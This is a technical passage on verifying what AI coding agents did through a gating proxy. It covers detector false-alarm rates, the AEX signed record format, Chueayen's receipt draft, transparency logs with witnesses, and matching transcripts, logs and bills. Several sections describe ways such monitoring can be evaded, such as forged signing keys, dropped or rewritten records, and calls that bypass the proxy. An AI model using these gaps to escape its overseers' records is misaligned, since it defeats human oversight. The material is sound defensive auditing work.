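Measured error rates vary so widely that a product's headline accuracy is of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that Aegis, a tool-call firewall unrelated to Xie and colleagues' router of the same name, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 ms. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which simulates customer service, one check blocked between 0% and 5.9% of the legitimate calls that would change data, depending on the model behind the agent. A stricter check stopped more attacks but blocked 18.4% to 38.3% of the legitimate calls.

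*Parallax* (2026) is closer to the running case, because its harmless actions included package installs and builds. It blocked none of 50 legitimate actions with the default settings and 18 with the strictest settings. A classifier caused 14 of those 18 blocks. It was trained on malicious prompts, so it was poorly suited to judging file writes. The result with the default settings is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still block none of 50 legitimate actions about 8% of the time.

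The match between training data and real traffic matters just as much when a gate screens tool results for planted instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors of such instructions on harmless tool outputs and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One detector gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, that detector caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. The best detector in the study, trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks in the two agent benchmarks at the same false-alarm allowance.

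An operator should therefore test a check on the team's own traffic before letting it refuse anything. API7's gateway has a monitor mode that records what it would have blocked but still forwards the message. Uber does something similar with each new policy. Pal and colleagues report that in production their guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of interactions and wrongly allows under 2%, compared with 3.6% and 4.7% on their own benchmark. These are the company's own figures. Pal and colleagues also caution that someone has to label a sample of the traffic to tell which blocks were mistakes, so the block rate alone doesn't give the error rate.

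### What a recorded verdict establishes

For each interaction, Uber's guardrail logs the decision, the agent, the policy version and the outcome, among other things. In the running case, a similar entry might show that version 14 of the team's policy returned "allow" for the command `pytest tests/test_login.py`. If the entry is genuine, the reviewer knows that this version of the policy gave this result on this content. She still needs the policy's text to know what it forbids, and she needs to know whether the gate was enforcing the policy or only monitoring. If the policy is a fixed set of rules, she can run it again on the same content and compare the results, but if it uses a model as judge, a second run may give a different result.

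The verdict doesn't establish that the content was safe. Frost presents his own system as proof of conformance to a policy, not as evidence of safety. In the example with 10,000 calls, the gate allows about 9,891, including one harmful call whose record looks the same as all the others.

The verdict also doesn't establish that the client ran the permitted command as written, because the proxy can't see what happens on the developer's machine. Similarly, if the gate refused the `git push`, the record shows that the proxy didn't deliver that command, but the developer could still have run it in another terminal.

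## Recording and signing one exchange

A verdict such as "version 14 of the policy allowed this command" helps a reviewer only if she can tie it to an exact request and response. In the simplest case, a signature over the hashes of the request and response is enough. But two programs can write the same JSON differently, a response can arrive in pieces, and the gate may have altered either message in transit. AEX, a record format that Guan proposed in March 2026, handles all three cases.

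AEX adds one top-level field, `attestation`, to the client's request and to the response, and leaves the rest of both unchanged. In the request, the client can set the field to `true` or use it to send a nonce, a random value it generates for that request. It can also set a `required` flag, which means that a service unable to produce a record should return an error instead of an ordinary answer. A gateway that drops fields it doesn't recognise would delete the whole `attestation` object, including this flag, before it reached the service, so the client should itself treat an answer without a record as a failure.

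### Canonical JSON and the request commitment

These two requests have the same meaning:

`{"model": "large-model", "temperature": 1.0}`

`{"temperature":1,"model":"large-model"}`

But their hashes are completely different. AEX therefore uses a published standard called JCS to put JSON into a canonical form before hashing it. The standard fixes the order of the fields, removes the spaces and allows only one way to write each number and string. Both requests become `{"model":"large-model","temperature":1}`.

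Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, warns that common JSON libraries disagree about whether to write é directly or as `\u00e9`, and about how to write very small numbers. If a comment in the source code contains an accented name, the reviewer's software could compute a different hash from the proxy's and report tampering where there was none. Chueayen also rejects any object that repeats a field, because it has no single canonical form.

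The client then chooses how much of the request the commitment covers. AEX has three binding modes:

- `full` covers the whole request apart from the `attestation` field.
- `top_level_exclude` covers everything except the fields that the client names.
- `top_level_include` covers only the fields that the client names.

The partial modes are useful when the client expects some program on the way to change a harmless field, such as a tracking number.

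In the `top_level_include` mode, the commitment also covers the absence of any named field that the request doesn't contain. Suppose the coding agent names `model`, `messages`, `tools` and `tool_choice`, but doesn't set `tool_choice`, which can force the model to call a particular tool. AEX puts `tool_choice` on a list of absent fields and includes the list in the hash. If a program between the client and the proxy adds a `tool_choice` that forces a shell command, the proxy computes its commitment with the field present. The reviewer computes hers from the client's original request, where the field is absent, so the two commitments don't match. Without this rule, a verifier might skip a missing field.

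The protection covers only the fields that the client named. If the intruding program adds an unlisted field, the commitment stays the same. In the other two modes, any new field changes the hash unless the client excluded it by name, so `full` is the better default for a coding agent. All three modes work only on top-level fields. The entire conversation is one such field, `messages`, so the client can't exclude just the one message that contains a password.

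Let *R* be the request without its `attestation` field, *B* the binding mode with its named fields, and *N* the nonce. In simplified form, the request commitment is

*a* = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(*B*, chosen fields of *R*, absent fields, *N*)).

The label at the front marks this as the hash of a request. Responses have a different label, so nobody can pass off one kind of hash as the other.

### The output commitment and the signature

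For a response *O* that arrives in one piece, the proxy computes

output commitment = SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ JCS(*O*)).

*O* is the whole response apart from the record itself. It includes the text, the tool calls, the token counts and the model name that the provider returned. The proxy then signs the record with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. For one exchange of the coding agent, the result might look like this, with the long values cut short:

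```json
"attestation": {
  "kind": "terminal",
  "iss": "https://proxy.example",
  "request_commit": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "output_mode": "non_stream",
  "output_commit": "sha256:e40b...",
  "nonce": "Q81x...",
  "alg": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "proxy-key-1",
  "sig": "..."
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `kid` identifies which of its keys made the signature. Since the record contains only hashes of the exchange, the reviewer also needs the request and the response, either from the developer or from the proxy's storage. If the developer has changed "1 failed" to "1 passed" in the saved request, the hash the reviewer computes from it won't match `request_commit`. Because one signature covers both commitments, the developer can't pair a good response with a different request.

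### A response that arrives in pieces

AEX links the pieces of a streamed response in a hash chain, in which each value depends on all the pieces before it. If the proxy signed each piece separately, someone could delete one and every remaining signature would still verify.

The proxy first hashes each chunk *C*ᵢ together with its position *i*:

*H*ᵢ = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ *i* ‖ JCS(*C*ᵢ)).

The chain starts from the request, so the same response to another request would give a different chain:

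chain₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ *a* ‖ *b*).

Here *b* is the commitment to the request as altered on the way. If nobody altered it, *b* equals *a*. Each chunk then extends the chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ).

Suppose the model wants to rehearse a push to the shared repository without carrying it out, and the command arrives in three chunks. *C*₁ contains `{"command": "git push`, *C*₂ contains ` --dry-run` and *C*₃ contains `"}`. The proxy computes

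chain₁ = SHA-256(chain₀ ‖ *H*₁)

chain₂ = SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ *H*₂)

chain₃ = SHA-256(chain₂ ‖ *H*₃)

The proxy signs chain₃ and attaches the signature and the number of chunks to the last chunk. If *C*₂ were deleted, the command and the JSON would still be valid, but the client would carry out a real push. The table shows how the verifier detects this deletion and some other changes. *H*(*i*, *C*) is the hash of chunk *C* at position *i*.

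| Chunks received | What the verifier computes | How the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| *C*₁, *C*₃ (middle chunk deleted) | SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ *H*(2, *C*₃)) | The value differs from the signed chain₃, and the count is 2 instead of 3 |
| *C*₁, *C*₃, *C*₂ (order changed) | SHA-256(SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ *H*(2, *C*₃)) ‖ *H*(3, *C*₂)) | The value differs from chain₃, and the signature isn't on the last chunk |
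| *C*₁, *C*₂ (last chunk missing) | chain₂ | The final signature is missing too |
| *C*₁, *C*₂, with the signature moved onto *C*₂ | chain₂ | The value differs from chain₃, and the count is 2 instead of 3 |

To hide any of these changes, an attacker would need a signature over the new chain value, and only the issuer's private key can make one.

The chain also depends on where the chunks begin and end. Many clients join the chunks into one message and save only that, which isn't enough to rebuild the chain. The chunks have to be stored as they arrived, and the proxy is the obvious place to store them.

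A long response may break off before the final signature arrives, so an issuer can add checkpoints, which are signatures over the chain so far and the number of chunks it covers. If the connection fails after chunk 230 and the last checkpoint was at chunk 200, the reviewer can rely on the first 200 chunks. She knows that the response is incomplete, but not whether a fault or a person cut it off. The client still shouldn't run a command based only on a checkpoint, because the next chunk could change what the command does.

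### Recording an alteration

A gate that masks a password changes the request, so the client's version and the provider's version have different hashes. If the record did not explain such changes, the verifier would have to treat them all as tampering or let them all pass.

AEX handles this with signed receipts for alterations. Each receipt identifies the party that made the change and gives the commitments before and after it. In Guan's examples, it also includes a label for the policy applied. Suppose one program removes old messages and the gate then masks a password. The first receipt links *a* to a middle value *m*, and the second links *m* to *b*. The verifier checks that the receipts start at *a*, end at *b* and leave no gap. Every step must use the same binding mode and nonce, so no program can reduce what the commitment covers.

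Receipts for altered responses work in a similar way. An origin receipt commits to the complete original response, and further receipts link it to the response the client received. If the gate replaced a `git push` with a refusal message, the receipts would show the reviewer that the message came from the gate. In Guan's examples, the provider signs the origin receipt. If the provider signs nothing, the proxy would have to sign that receipt too, and the reviewer would have only the proxy's account of what the provider sent.

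An alteration receipt contains only hashes, so it can't show whether the change was reasonable. A receipt labelled as password masking could be for a change that replaced the whole prompt. The reviewer should ask for the original and altered versions whenever the difference could matter.

Checkpoints can't be combined with an altered response. A checkpoint covers the first chunks exactly as the source produced them. If the gate changes one of these chunks, the client's copy no longer gives the same chain value, and the alteration receipts link only complete responses. Guan left out receipts for partial responses because they would make the format and its verifiers much more complex. Moving the boundaries between chunks also counts as an alteration, so a proxy whose gate holds each tool call until it is complete and releases it as one chunk can't pass on a provider's checkpoints, even if the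 command's text is unchanged.

NanoGPT's *TEE verification* describes a working service that has signed receipts for some exchanges, but none that record the changes NanoGPT makes to them. NanoGPT resells access to models and sends some requests through a gateway run by another company, RedPill, which signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and response bodies. NanoGPT adapts every request before forwarding it and normally rebuilds non-streaming replies, so the customer's copies of a non-streaming exchange can't be expected to match either hash.

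Customers can ask for an exact mode that returns RedPill's bytes unchanged, so the response matches again, but they lose NanoGPT's repairs to tool calls, its retries after empty replies and its attempts to use another provider. The request hash still covers what NanoGPT sent to RedPill, not what the customer sent to NanoGPT. A stream that breaks off usually has no receipt at all, and checkpoints are meant for this case. NanoGPT found in its tests that receipts were gone from RedPill within a day, so anyone who needs them should save each one as soon as the reply ends.

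### Checking the record

The reviewer's software now has the request, the response and the record. It takes these steps, all of which must succeed:

1. Find the issuer on the reviewer's own list of trusted issuers and fetch its public key.
2. Check the signature.
3. Recompute the request commitment from the client's original request, the binding mode and the nonce, and compare it with the record.
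4. Recompute the output commitment from the response, or from its chunks in order, and compare that too.
5. If there are alteration receipts, check the issuer and signature of each one and make sure that they link up.

Guan recommends reporting one of eight results instead of a plain "valid" or "invalid".

| Result | What happened | What the reviewer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| `verified_complete` | Every check succeeded | The whole exchange, as far as she trusts the issuers |
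| `verified_prefix` | A checkpoint verified and the stream is still running | The chunks up to the checkpoint |
| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A checkpoint verified, but the final signature is missing or unusable | The chunks up to the last checkpoint |
| `truncated_without_terminal` | The stream ended with no valid final signature | Nothing |
| `unattested_or_out_of_scope` | There is no applicable record | Nothing |
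| `request_mismatch` | Her copy of the request differs from the signed one | Nothing, until she finds out which copy changed |
| `key_unavailable` | The software couldn't obtain the right key | Nothing yet |
| `tampered` | The signature failed, the response didn't match or the receipts didn't link up | Nothing |

The separate results help an operator distinguish a network fault from an attack. They are less useful for judging a developer's honesty, because a developer who alters a response can also delete its final signature, which changes the result from `tampered` to `truncated_without_terminal`. A reviewer checking a claim that an agent finished a fix should therefore accept only `verified_complete`.

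People are most likely to skip the first step. Suppose the developer creates a new key pair, which takes less than a second, and publishes the public key on their own domain at the address where AEX verifiers look for keys. They then change "1 failed" to "1 passed", recompute the hashes and sign the result. The signature is valid and every commitment matches. The reviewer can detect the forgery only by checking her list, and only if she wrote it before she saw the record. The same applies to whoever signs the alteration receipts. In Chueayen's format the mistake is even easier to make because the receipt includes the public key. As Chueayen points out, a check against that key alone proves that the receipt is intact but not who issued it.

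A key that was once trustworthy can also be stolen. The issuer chooses the time written in the record, so a thief could sign a forgery today and date it last year. Detecting that requires evidence from outside the record, such as a log that another party watches. The reviewer can, however, establish an earliest date herself by giving the team a random value before the work starts. If the client includes that value in every nonce, the issuer must have made those signatures after she released it.

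Checking records takes little time. Guan's prototype ran on a single machine, with two proxies, a simulated provider and a gateway that acted as the verifier. All 100 benchmark runs, 20 in each of five scenarios, ended in `verified_complete`. The gateway's median verification time ranged from 0.495 ms for a plain response to 1.491 ms for a streamed response with an alteration receipt. At the slower median, checking the agent's 20 requests would take about 30 ms.

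The five benchmark scenarios were all meant to succeed, and separate tests covered mismatches, tampering and broken streams. Fetching keys over the internet would add time that the prototype didn't measure. There was only one implementation, so the result of 100 out of 100 doesn't show whether two teams' software would compute the same hashes. Differing hashes seem the most likely problem, because JSON libraries handle accents and small numbers differently.

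### Guessing the content behind a hash

A hash hides its content only from people who can't guess it. Suppose the gate masked a six-digit access code in a request, and the reviewer received the masked version and the record, which contains *a*, the commitment to the original. The code is the only part of the original that she doesn't know. She can insert each of the million possible codes into the request, hash the result, and compare it with *a*. If the request is 100 KB and her computer hashes 1 GB per second, each guess takes 0.1 ms and the whole search takes at most 100 seconds.

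Guan recommends nonces partly to protect against this kind of guessing. But AEX echoes the nonce in the record, so anyone who holds the complete record can include the nonce in every guess, and the search takes no longer than it would without one. The nonce protects only against people who have the commitment but not the nonce, for example from a published list of hashes. It also prevents an observer from noticing that two commitments belong to the same request.

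The output commitment for a response sent in one piece contains no nonce. Providers usually put a long random identifier in each response, which happens to make guessing the response impractical for anyone who doesn't know the identifier.

Chueayen suggests a keyed hash whose key the issuer keeps secret from verifiers. This prevents anyone without the key from testing guesses, but it also prevents the reviewer from checking a genuine request herself. She would have to ask the operator whether the request matches, although the record was meant to let her check without relying on the operator's word.

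One compromise is to add a fresh secret value, or nonce, to each hash, leave it out of the record and give it only to people entitled to check that request. This would stop everyone else from guessing the hashed contents. The reviewer could still guess the masked access code, because AEX requires the same nonce for the original and altered requests, so the nonce she needs to check the masked version also lets her test guesses at the code. Separate nonces would fix this, but AEX doesn't allow them. For now, operators should treat the records as confidential and replace any password that reached the gate.

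### Content that did not cross the proxy

A commitment covers only what the issuer received. This is enough when the client resends the whole conversation each time, but some provider interfaces let a request refer to content that the provider already holds. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a `conversation` field that names a stored conversation, whose items the provider places before the new input. OpenAI also accepts the identifier of a previous response, or the identifier of a prompt template along with its version and variables. In simplified form, the coding agent's request could then be as short as this:

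`{"model": "large-model", "previous_response_id": "resp_81", "input": "1 failed"}`

The record commits to the identifier `resp_81`, but not to the instructions and source code that the model received because of it.

If the proxy also recorded the exchange that produced `resp_81`, and the ones before it, the reviewer can rebuild the conversation from those records. A stored conversation is harder to rebuild because other calls can add items to it, including calls that bypassed the proxy. She may not be able to get the missing parts from the provider, since OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, although items in a stored conversation don't have that limit.

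Token counts provide a partial check. With each new request in a chain of responses, OpenAI bills the earlier input tokens again. If the visible request comes to about 50 tokens and the signed response reports 40,000 input tokens, the model must have received a lot of text that the record doesn't cover. The reviewer can tell roughly how much text is missing, but not what it was.

The better solution is for the gate to refuse requests that use any of these fields, so the client has to send the full history. Since OpenAI bills for the earlier tokens either way, resending them should add little beyond bandwidth use. A client that uses the `top_level_include` mode should also name `previous_response_id`, `conversation` and `prompt`, so that the record commits to their absence.

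Tools that run at the provider, such as Anthropic's web search, leave a similar gap. The response contains both the call and its result, so the record establishes which search results the provider returned, but the search itself did not pass through the proxy.

Some of these tools can make changes as well as look things up. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists a connector for MCP, a common protocol for linking models to outside services, among the tools that run on Anthropic's servers. A model could use such a connector to change a ticket in the team's issue tracker without any of that traffic passing through the proxy. To prevent such a call, the gate has to refuse the request that makes the tool available. Holding the response would be too late, because the provider has already run the tool.

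### The IETF draft on attestation receipts

Chueayen's format is a smaller alternative to AEX. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that one person has posted with the IETF, and has not become a standard. The current version, which Chueayen published on 8 August 2026, expires in February 2027. The two formats record different things:

| | AEX | Chueayen's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hash of all or some fields, plus a second hash if someone altered the request | Hash of the whole request as the caller sent it |
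| Response | Hash of the response, or a chain over its chunks | Nothing |
| Gate's verdict | No separate field | Allowed, blocked, or suppressed as a loop |
| Policy | Label on an alteration receipt | List of policy identifiers |
| Model | Inside the hashed request and response | Named in plain text |
| Time | Optional | Required, but the issuer chooses it |
| Nonce | Optional | None |

The reviewer can use a valid receipt in Chueayen's format to establish that the issuer attested to allowing a particular request to go to the named model, but the receipt doesn't cover the response, so the developer could present any edit as the model's answer. The operator can't simply add a response hash, because verifiers must reject a receipt that contains an unknown top-level field. Another draft, *Attested Inference Receipt*, posted with the IETF (2026), includes hashes of both input and output, but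 it is meant for models that run inside an enclave.

Chueayen's request hash also covers the text before any masking. If the gate masked a password, the receipt commits to a request the provider never received and contains no hash of the masked version the provider received.

Chueayen's draft, unlike AEX, has a field for the gate's verdict. An AEX issuer can sign the error that a client receives after a refusal, but the format has no standard place for the rule that caused the refusal. The draft's list of verdicts is still too short for the gates that companies run, because it has no value for an altered message, a response that the gate cut off, or a request that the gate let through after a check timed out.

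In the abstract of the draft's July version, Chueayen wrote that someone who didn't trust the issuer's systems could still verify offline "what was decided". The August version says only that they can verify what the issuer's key attested was decided. The narrower claim is correct, and it applies equally to an AEX record.

An operator whose proxy gates traffic needs a single signature over AEX's commitments, Chueayen's verdict, the policy's version and a list of any checks that didn't finish. If the proxy issued a separate record in each format, a reviewer could match the two only by the request they share. That match can be ambiguous, because an agent that retries after an error may send the same request twice and get two different answers.

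## Keeping the history of exchanges and finding gaps in it

A reviewer can receive nothing but valid records and still be missing the one that matters. Suppose the coding agent's work ends with four exchanges:

- *r*₁: the client reports "1 failed", and the model returns an edit.
- *r*₂: the client reports that it made the edit, and the model asks for the test again.
- *r*₃: the client reports "1 passed", and the model asks for the full test suite.
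- *r*₄: the client reports "12 failed".

If the developer hands over the first three and leaves out *r*₄, every signature still verifies and the fix looks finished, because each signature covers a single exchange and doesn't depend on the others.

Coding agents happen to provide some protection because the client resends the whole conversation each time. If *r*₂ were missing, its text would still appear in the request of *r*₃. This doesn't protect the last exchange, a separate conversation that the agent opened, or a long history that the client has condensed into a summary.

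### Numbers and chains

The simplest remedy is for the proxy to number its records and sign each number along with the rest of the record. A reviewer who receives records 1, 2 and 4 then knows that 3 is missing, but she can't detect a missing record at the end of the sequence. The proxy can address this by signing a closing record that states the total. However, an operator who holds the signing key can sign a false total or renumber the records to hide a gap. Each session should also have its own counter. With one counter for the whole company, the reviewer would find a gap wherever another developer's agent made a call.

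A hash chain across records fixes their content as well as their order. It works like the chain inside a streamed response, with whole records in place of chunks:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Changing *r*₂ changes *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, so an intruder who edits one row of the log breaks the chain. Cullis' *Audit chain TSA anchoring* (2026) describes an audit table that works this way, in a database that also blocks updates and deletions. Cullis concedes that an operator with write access to the database could rewrite the whole history and recompute every hash. Recomputing a few dozen hashes takes well under a second. Signing the hashes doesn't prevent such a rewrite if the operator also holds the signing key.

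The chain can reveal that the operator has rewritten the history once someone else has a copy of its latest hash. If the reviewer received *h*₄ on Tuesday, the operator can't show her a different history on Friday that ends in the same hash. Most of the other remedies are ways to keep a copy of such a hash where the operator can't change it.

### A Merkle tree of four records

To check *r*₁ against the latest hash of a chain, the reviewer needs every later record, including other people's exchanges. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

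```
          R4
        /    \
       A      B
      / \    / \
     L1  L2 L3  L4
     |   |  |   |
     r1  r2 r3  r4
```

The proxy first hashes each record, so *L*₁ = *H*(*r*₁) and so on. It then computes

*A* = *H*(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), *B* = *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄) and *R*₄ = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*).

*R*₄ is the root, and it changes if any record changes. (Real logs also label the hashes of records and pairs differently, as AEX does for requests and responses.)

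An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For *r*₃, the operator supplies *L*₄ and *A*. The reviewer hashes *r*₃ to get *L*₃, combines it with *L*₄ to get *B*, combines *A* with *B*, and compares the result with *R*₄. She never sees the other three records. In a tree of a million records she would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree only added records to an earlier one. When the log held three records, its root was *R*₃ = *H*(*A* ‖ *L*₃). To prove that the four-record tree extends it, the operator supplies *A*, *L*₃ and *L*₄, and the verifier checks two equations:

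*H*(*A* ‖ *L*₃) = *R*₃

*H*(*A* ‖ *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)) = *R*₄

If the operator had replaced *r*₂ in the meantime, *A* would have changed to *A*′. The proof would then fail, because the same value has to satisfy both equations, but the old root can be computed only from *A* and the new root only from *A*′.

This method comes from the web's certificate system. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025), the IETF published an experimental protocol in 2013 for logging TLS certificates publicly, so that anyone could audit the logs and the companies that issue certificates.

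The operator of such a log regularly signs a checkpoint, a statement of the log's size and root. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one. A dishonest operator could still break this rule and show the reviewer one tree and an auditor another. The reviewer and auditor can discover this only by comparing checkpoints, which would give them the operator's signature on two histories that can't both be true.

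### Timestamps and witnesses

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time, in the standard RFC 3161 format. Cullis periodically sends the latest hash of its chain to a public authority. The reply proves that the hash existed at that time, even if the operator and Cullis collude. If a dispute starts in November, neither the operator nor someone who has stolen the signing key can then make up a history and date it October.

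But the authority doesn't compare the hashes it stamps, so an operator could prepare two histories in October, have both stamped, and decide in November which one to show.

*CLL*, a draft posted with the IETF (2026), defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives checkpoints, checks them against earlier ones from the same log, and keeps or countersigns them. The *tlog witness* specification requires the new checkpoint to have the same root as the old one if their sizes are equal. If the log has grown, the operator must supply a consistency proof from the old size. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to countersign and may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

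When a witness receives its first checkpoint from a log, the old size is zero and the proof is empty. The witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, so the operator could have rewritten everything before it. The operator could also abandon a log that contains inconvenient entries and start another under a new name, for which the witness has no record. The reviewer should therefore settle the log's name, its key and the witnesses before the work starts.

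The table assumes that one dishonest operator holds both the log and its signing key.

| What the reviewer has | *r*₂ removed, the rest untouched | *r*₄ dropped from the end | Whole history rebuilt | Call never logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sequence numbers | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with no outside copy of a hash | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
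| Outside timestamp on the four-record history | Detected | Missed if the operator can hide this stamp and show an earlier one | Detected, unless the operator had the other history stamped too | Missed |
| Witness that countersigned *R*₄ | Detected | Detected, if she asks the witness for its latest checkpoint | Detected | Missed |

A log can pass all these checks and still contain evidence of problems that nobody has read. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that the operator behaves correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily stop before doing both. For example, a witness can guarantee that *r*₄ stays in the log, but someone has to read *r*₄ to learn that twelve tests failed.

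### Two services and the gap before anchoring

Traefik Labs added a log of this kind to its gateway in September 2026. According to *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, Help Net Security's report on the company's announcement, the gateway commits hashes of its log lines to a transparency log, while the lines stay in the customer's storage. Separate witnesses receive only checkpoints and proofs. A customer can let its auditor control a witness, and Traefik Labs founder Emile Vauge says the auditor can then challenge a rewritten history "even when the operator controls the log and its signing key".

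That claim is sound for history that a witness has already seen, and the announcement includes this condition. Traefik Labs' *What's new in Traefik Hub?* (2026) makes a broader claim in its notes on the test version, describing the feature as useful for proving to an auditor that logs are "complete and unaltered". A witness can support the claim that logs are unaltered but not that they are complete, because it can't detect a line that the gateway didn't write.

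The settings of the underlying log limit what the history can prove. Traefik Labs' *Logs and AccessLogs*, a manual that predates the feature, describes filters that keep only requests with certain status codes or above a certain duration. The listed fields include the size of a request but not its text. A tree built over these log entries alone could prove that a call took place and how large it was, but not what the model answered. Kong, which sells a rival gateway, also warns that standard access logs don't prove what an agent sent or what the model returned.

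ArkForge, a company that runs a signing proxy for other firms' agents, uses batches instead. According to ArkForge's *Full Content Index for LLMs*, the proxy hashes and signs each exchange immediately and groups the records into a Merkle tree. When a batch reaches 100 records or ten minutes have passed, ArkForge gets an outside timestamp on the root and enters it in Rekor, a public append-only log. Until then, the record has only ArkForge's own signature to support it.

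This delay matters because whoever holds the log and the key can still drop or replace a record that no outside party has seen. An agent that calls a model every 15 seconds makes 40 calls in ten minutes, so it could finish a whole bug fix before ArkForge anchors any of it. Traefik allows checkpoints as often as every 100 ms with local files, every second on Amazon's cloud and every 1.2 seconds on Google's. With a one-second interval, this agent would rarely have more than one exchange waiting for a checkpoint. But the operator signs those checkpoints, so it can still drop or replace records until a witness countersigns the checkpoint that covers them.

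The company that runs the agent can also cheat during the gap with Traefik's gateway, while with ArkForge's design it is ArkForge that can. ArkForge has less reason than that company to hide a failed test, but it has to handle the plaintext of every call.

An operator could close the gap by holding each response until a witness has countersigned its record. At one checkpoint a second, this could add as much as 40 seconds across the agent's 40 calls, plus the time the witness takes to reply. That seems reasonable for a command that deploys software but excessive for a test run. A proxy can at least write each record to disk before it releases the response. According to its manual, Traefik can keep log lines in memory before writing them out, which can improve performance, but a crash would then lose lines for calls that the client had already acted on.

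### Comparing the transcript, the log and the bill

To find calls that are missing from the log altogether, the reviewer needs lists that other parties kept. She has the agent's transcript, which the client writes, and the provider's bill. Suppose that for the whole session the transcript contains 43 calls, the proxy's log 40 and the bill 41.

She should first find out what each number counts. One response can contain several tool calls, so a transcript with 43 tool calls may come from far fewer model calls. Bosch (2026), in *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, audited 41,495 transcript files from one coding-agent deployment and found that the files gave no validated measure of how long a session or task lasted. For instance, 87 files spanned more than eight hours, but removing the longest pause from each brought 46 of them below eight hours.

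Suppose all three numbers do count model calls. The totals suggest that the proxy missed one billed call, since 41 − 40 = 1. But totals can hide differences that cancel out, so she should match the calls one by one, for example by the identifier in each response. The result might look like this:

| Where the call appears | Calls | Innocent explanation | Troubling explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
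| Transcript, log and bill | 38 | Normal | None from the count | Check the signed records |
| Transcript and log only | 2 | The gate refused the call, or a cache answered it | The operator invented the exchange, or another provider's model answered it | Read the gate's verdict and the address the proxy forwarded to, then ask for that provider's bill |
| Transcript and bill only | 2 | A filter left out the log line, or a crash lost it | The client bypassed the proxy with a copied key, or the operator deleted the record | Compare the times with restarts and filter settings, then with the witness's checkpoints |
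| Transcript only | 1 | The request failed before it left the machine | The client used another account or a local model, or made up the call | Read the client's error log and the sandbox's network log |
| Bill only | 1 | Another program shares the key, or the client crashed before it saved the call | Someone hid a call and copied its answer into the patch | Ask the provider which key made the call and when, then find out who held that key |

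The sums agree with the totals: 38 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 43 for the transcript, 38 + 2 = 40 for the log and 38 + 2 + 1 = 41 for the bill. Three billed calls are missing from the log, but the bill's total is only one higher because the log also contains two calls that the provider didn't bill.

Some gateway features routinely produce such mismatches. Help Net Security reported in March 2026 that Traefik's gateway can switch to another provider when one fails. The call then appears on the second provider's bill. The gateway records retries as a number within one log line, so one line may cover several attempts that reached the provider. It can also return a refusal with a success code, so a count of successes by status code will include refusals. The gateway in Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* records cached and failed calls as well as ordinary ones, and notes which client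 session each came from, which makes matching easier.

The reviewer should start with the three billed calls that have no record, because the provider has no obvious reason to invent them. If the log's sequence numbers run from 1 to 40 without a gap and a witness countersigned the log throughout the session, the records were probably not deleted. In that case, the proxy either failed to write them or never received the calls. The time of the last restart may show which happened.

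She should get the bill directly from the provider or check the account herself, since an operator who would delete a record might also edit a spreadsheet. If the bill gives only daily totals, she can't match individual calls, but she can compare token totals. If the signed responses report 1.90 million tokens and the provider billed 2.05 million for the same key and period, about 150,000 tokens have no record, which is far too many for one stray test message.

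The transcript is the weakest of the three lists, because whoever controls the client can write anything in it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for transcripts that covers messages, tool calls and reasoning. A signature would reveal edits made after signing, but not an entry that was false from the start.

Even if all 43 calls matched across the three lists, there could have been others, because a call made through a second account and left out of the transcript would not appear on any of the lists.

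### Keeping the content as well as the hashes

Once the reviewer has found the record of a suspicious call, she will want to read the exchange. A hash can confirm a copy that someone else kept, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the proxy stored only hashes and the developer has deleted the transcript, *r*₄ is still provably in the log, but no one can show what it contained about the twelve tests.

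Some formats leave the content out on purpose. *Acta Signed Receipts*, a draft posted with the IETF (2026), records the name of a tool, the decision and the time, but not the request. This protects secrets, but a coding agent does much of its work through a single shell tool, so the receipts for `pytest` and `git push` could both read "shell tool, allowed".

Keeping every exchange also puts secrets at risk. A password that enters the conversation at the third call appears in every later request until the session ends, and anyone who breaks into the archive gets it along with the team's source code.

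The usual compromise is to store the content separately from the record used to check the history. API Evangelist (2026) describes a design in which the central log holds only hashes and signatures, while anything that identifies a person stays in protected local logs. Traefik's log is similar. The operator can then restrict who reads the content without restricting who checks the history, and can delete a conversation without breaking the tree.

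After the operator deletes the content of an exchange, its hash remains, and someone could still test guesses about the content against it. Including a secret random value in each hash makes guessing impractical, provided that the operator deletes the value along with the content. The operator has to include these values from the start, because nobody can change the hashes of old records later.

The archive also has to contain the exact bytes or chunks, both versions of any altered message, and the random values, because a verifier needs them to recompute the hashes. Whoever keeps the archive should set the retention period to cover the time in which someone might dispute the patch, and check that no other setting deletes files sooner. For example, Traefik can delete old general log files by age or number, though it doesn't by default. If someone turns that on, the tree will still contain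 the hashes of log lines that have been deleted.

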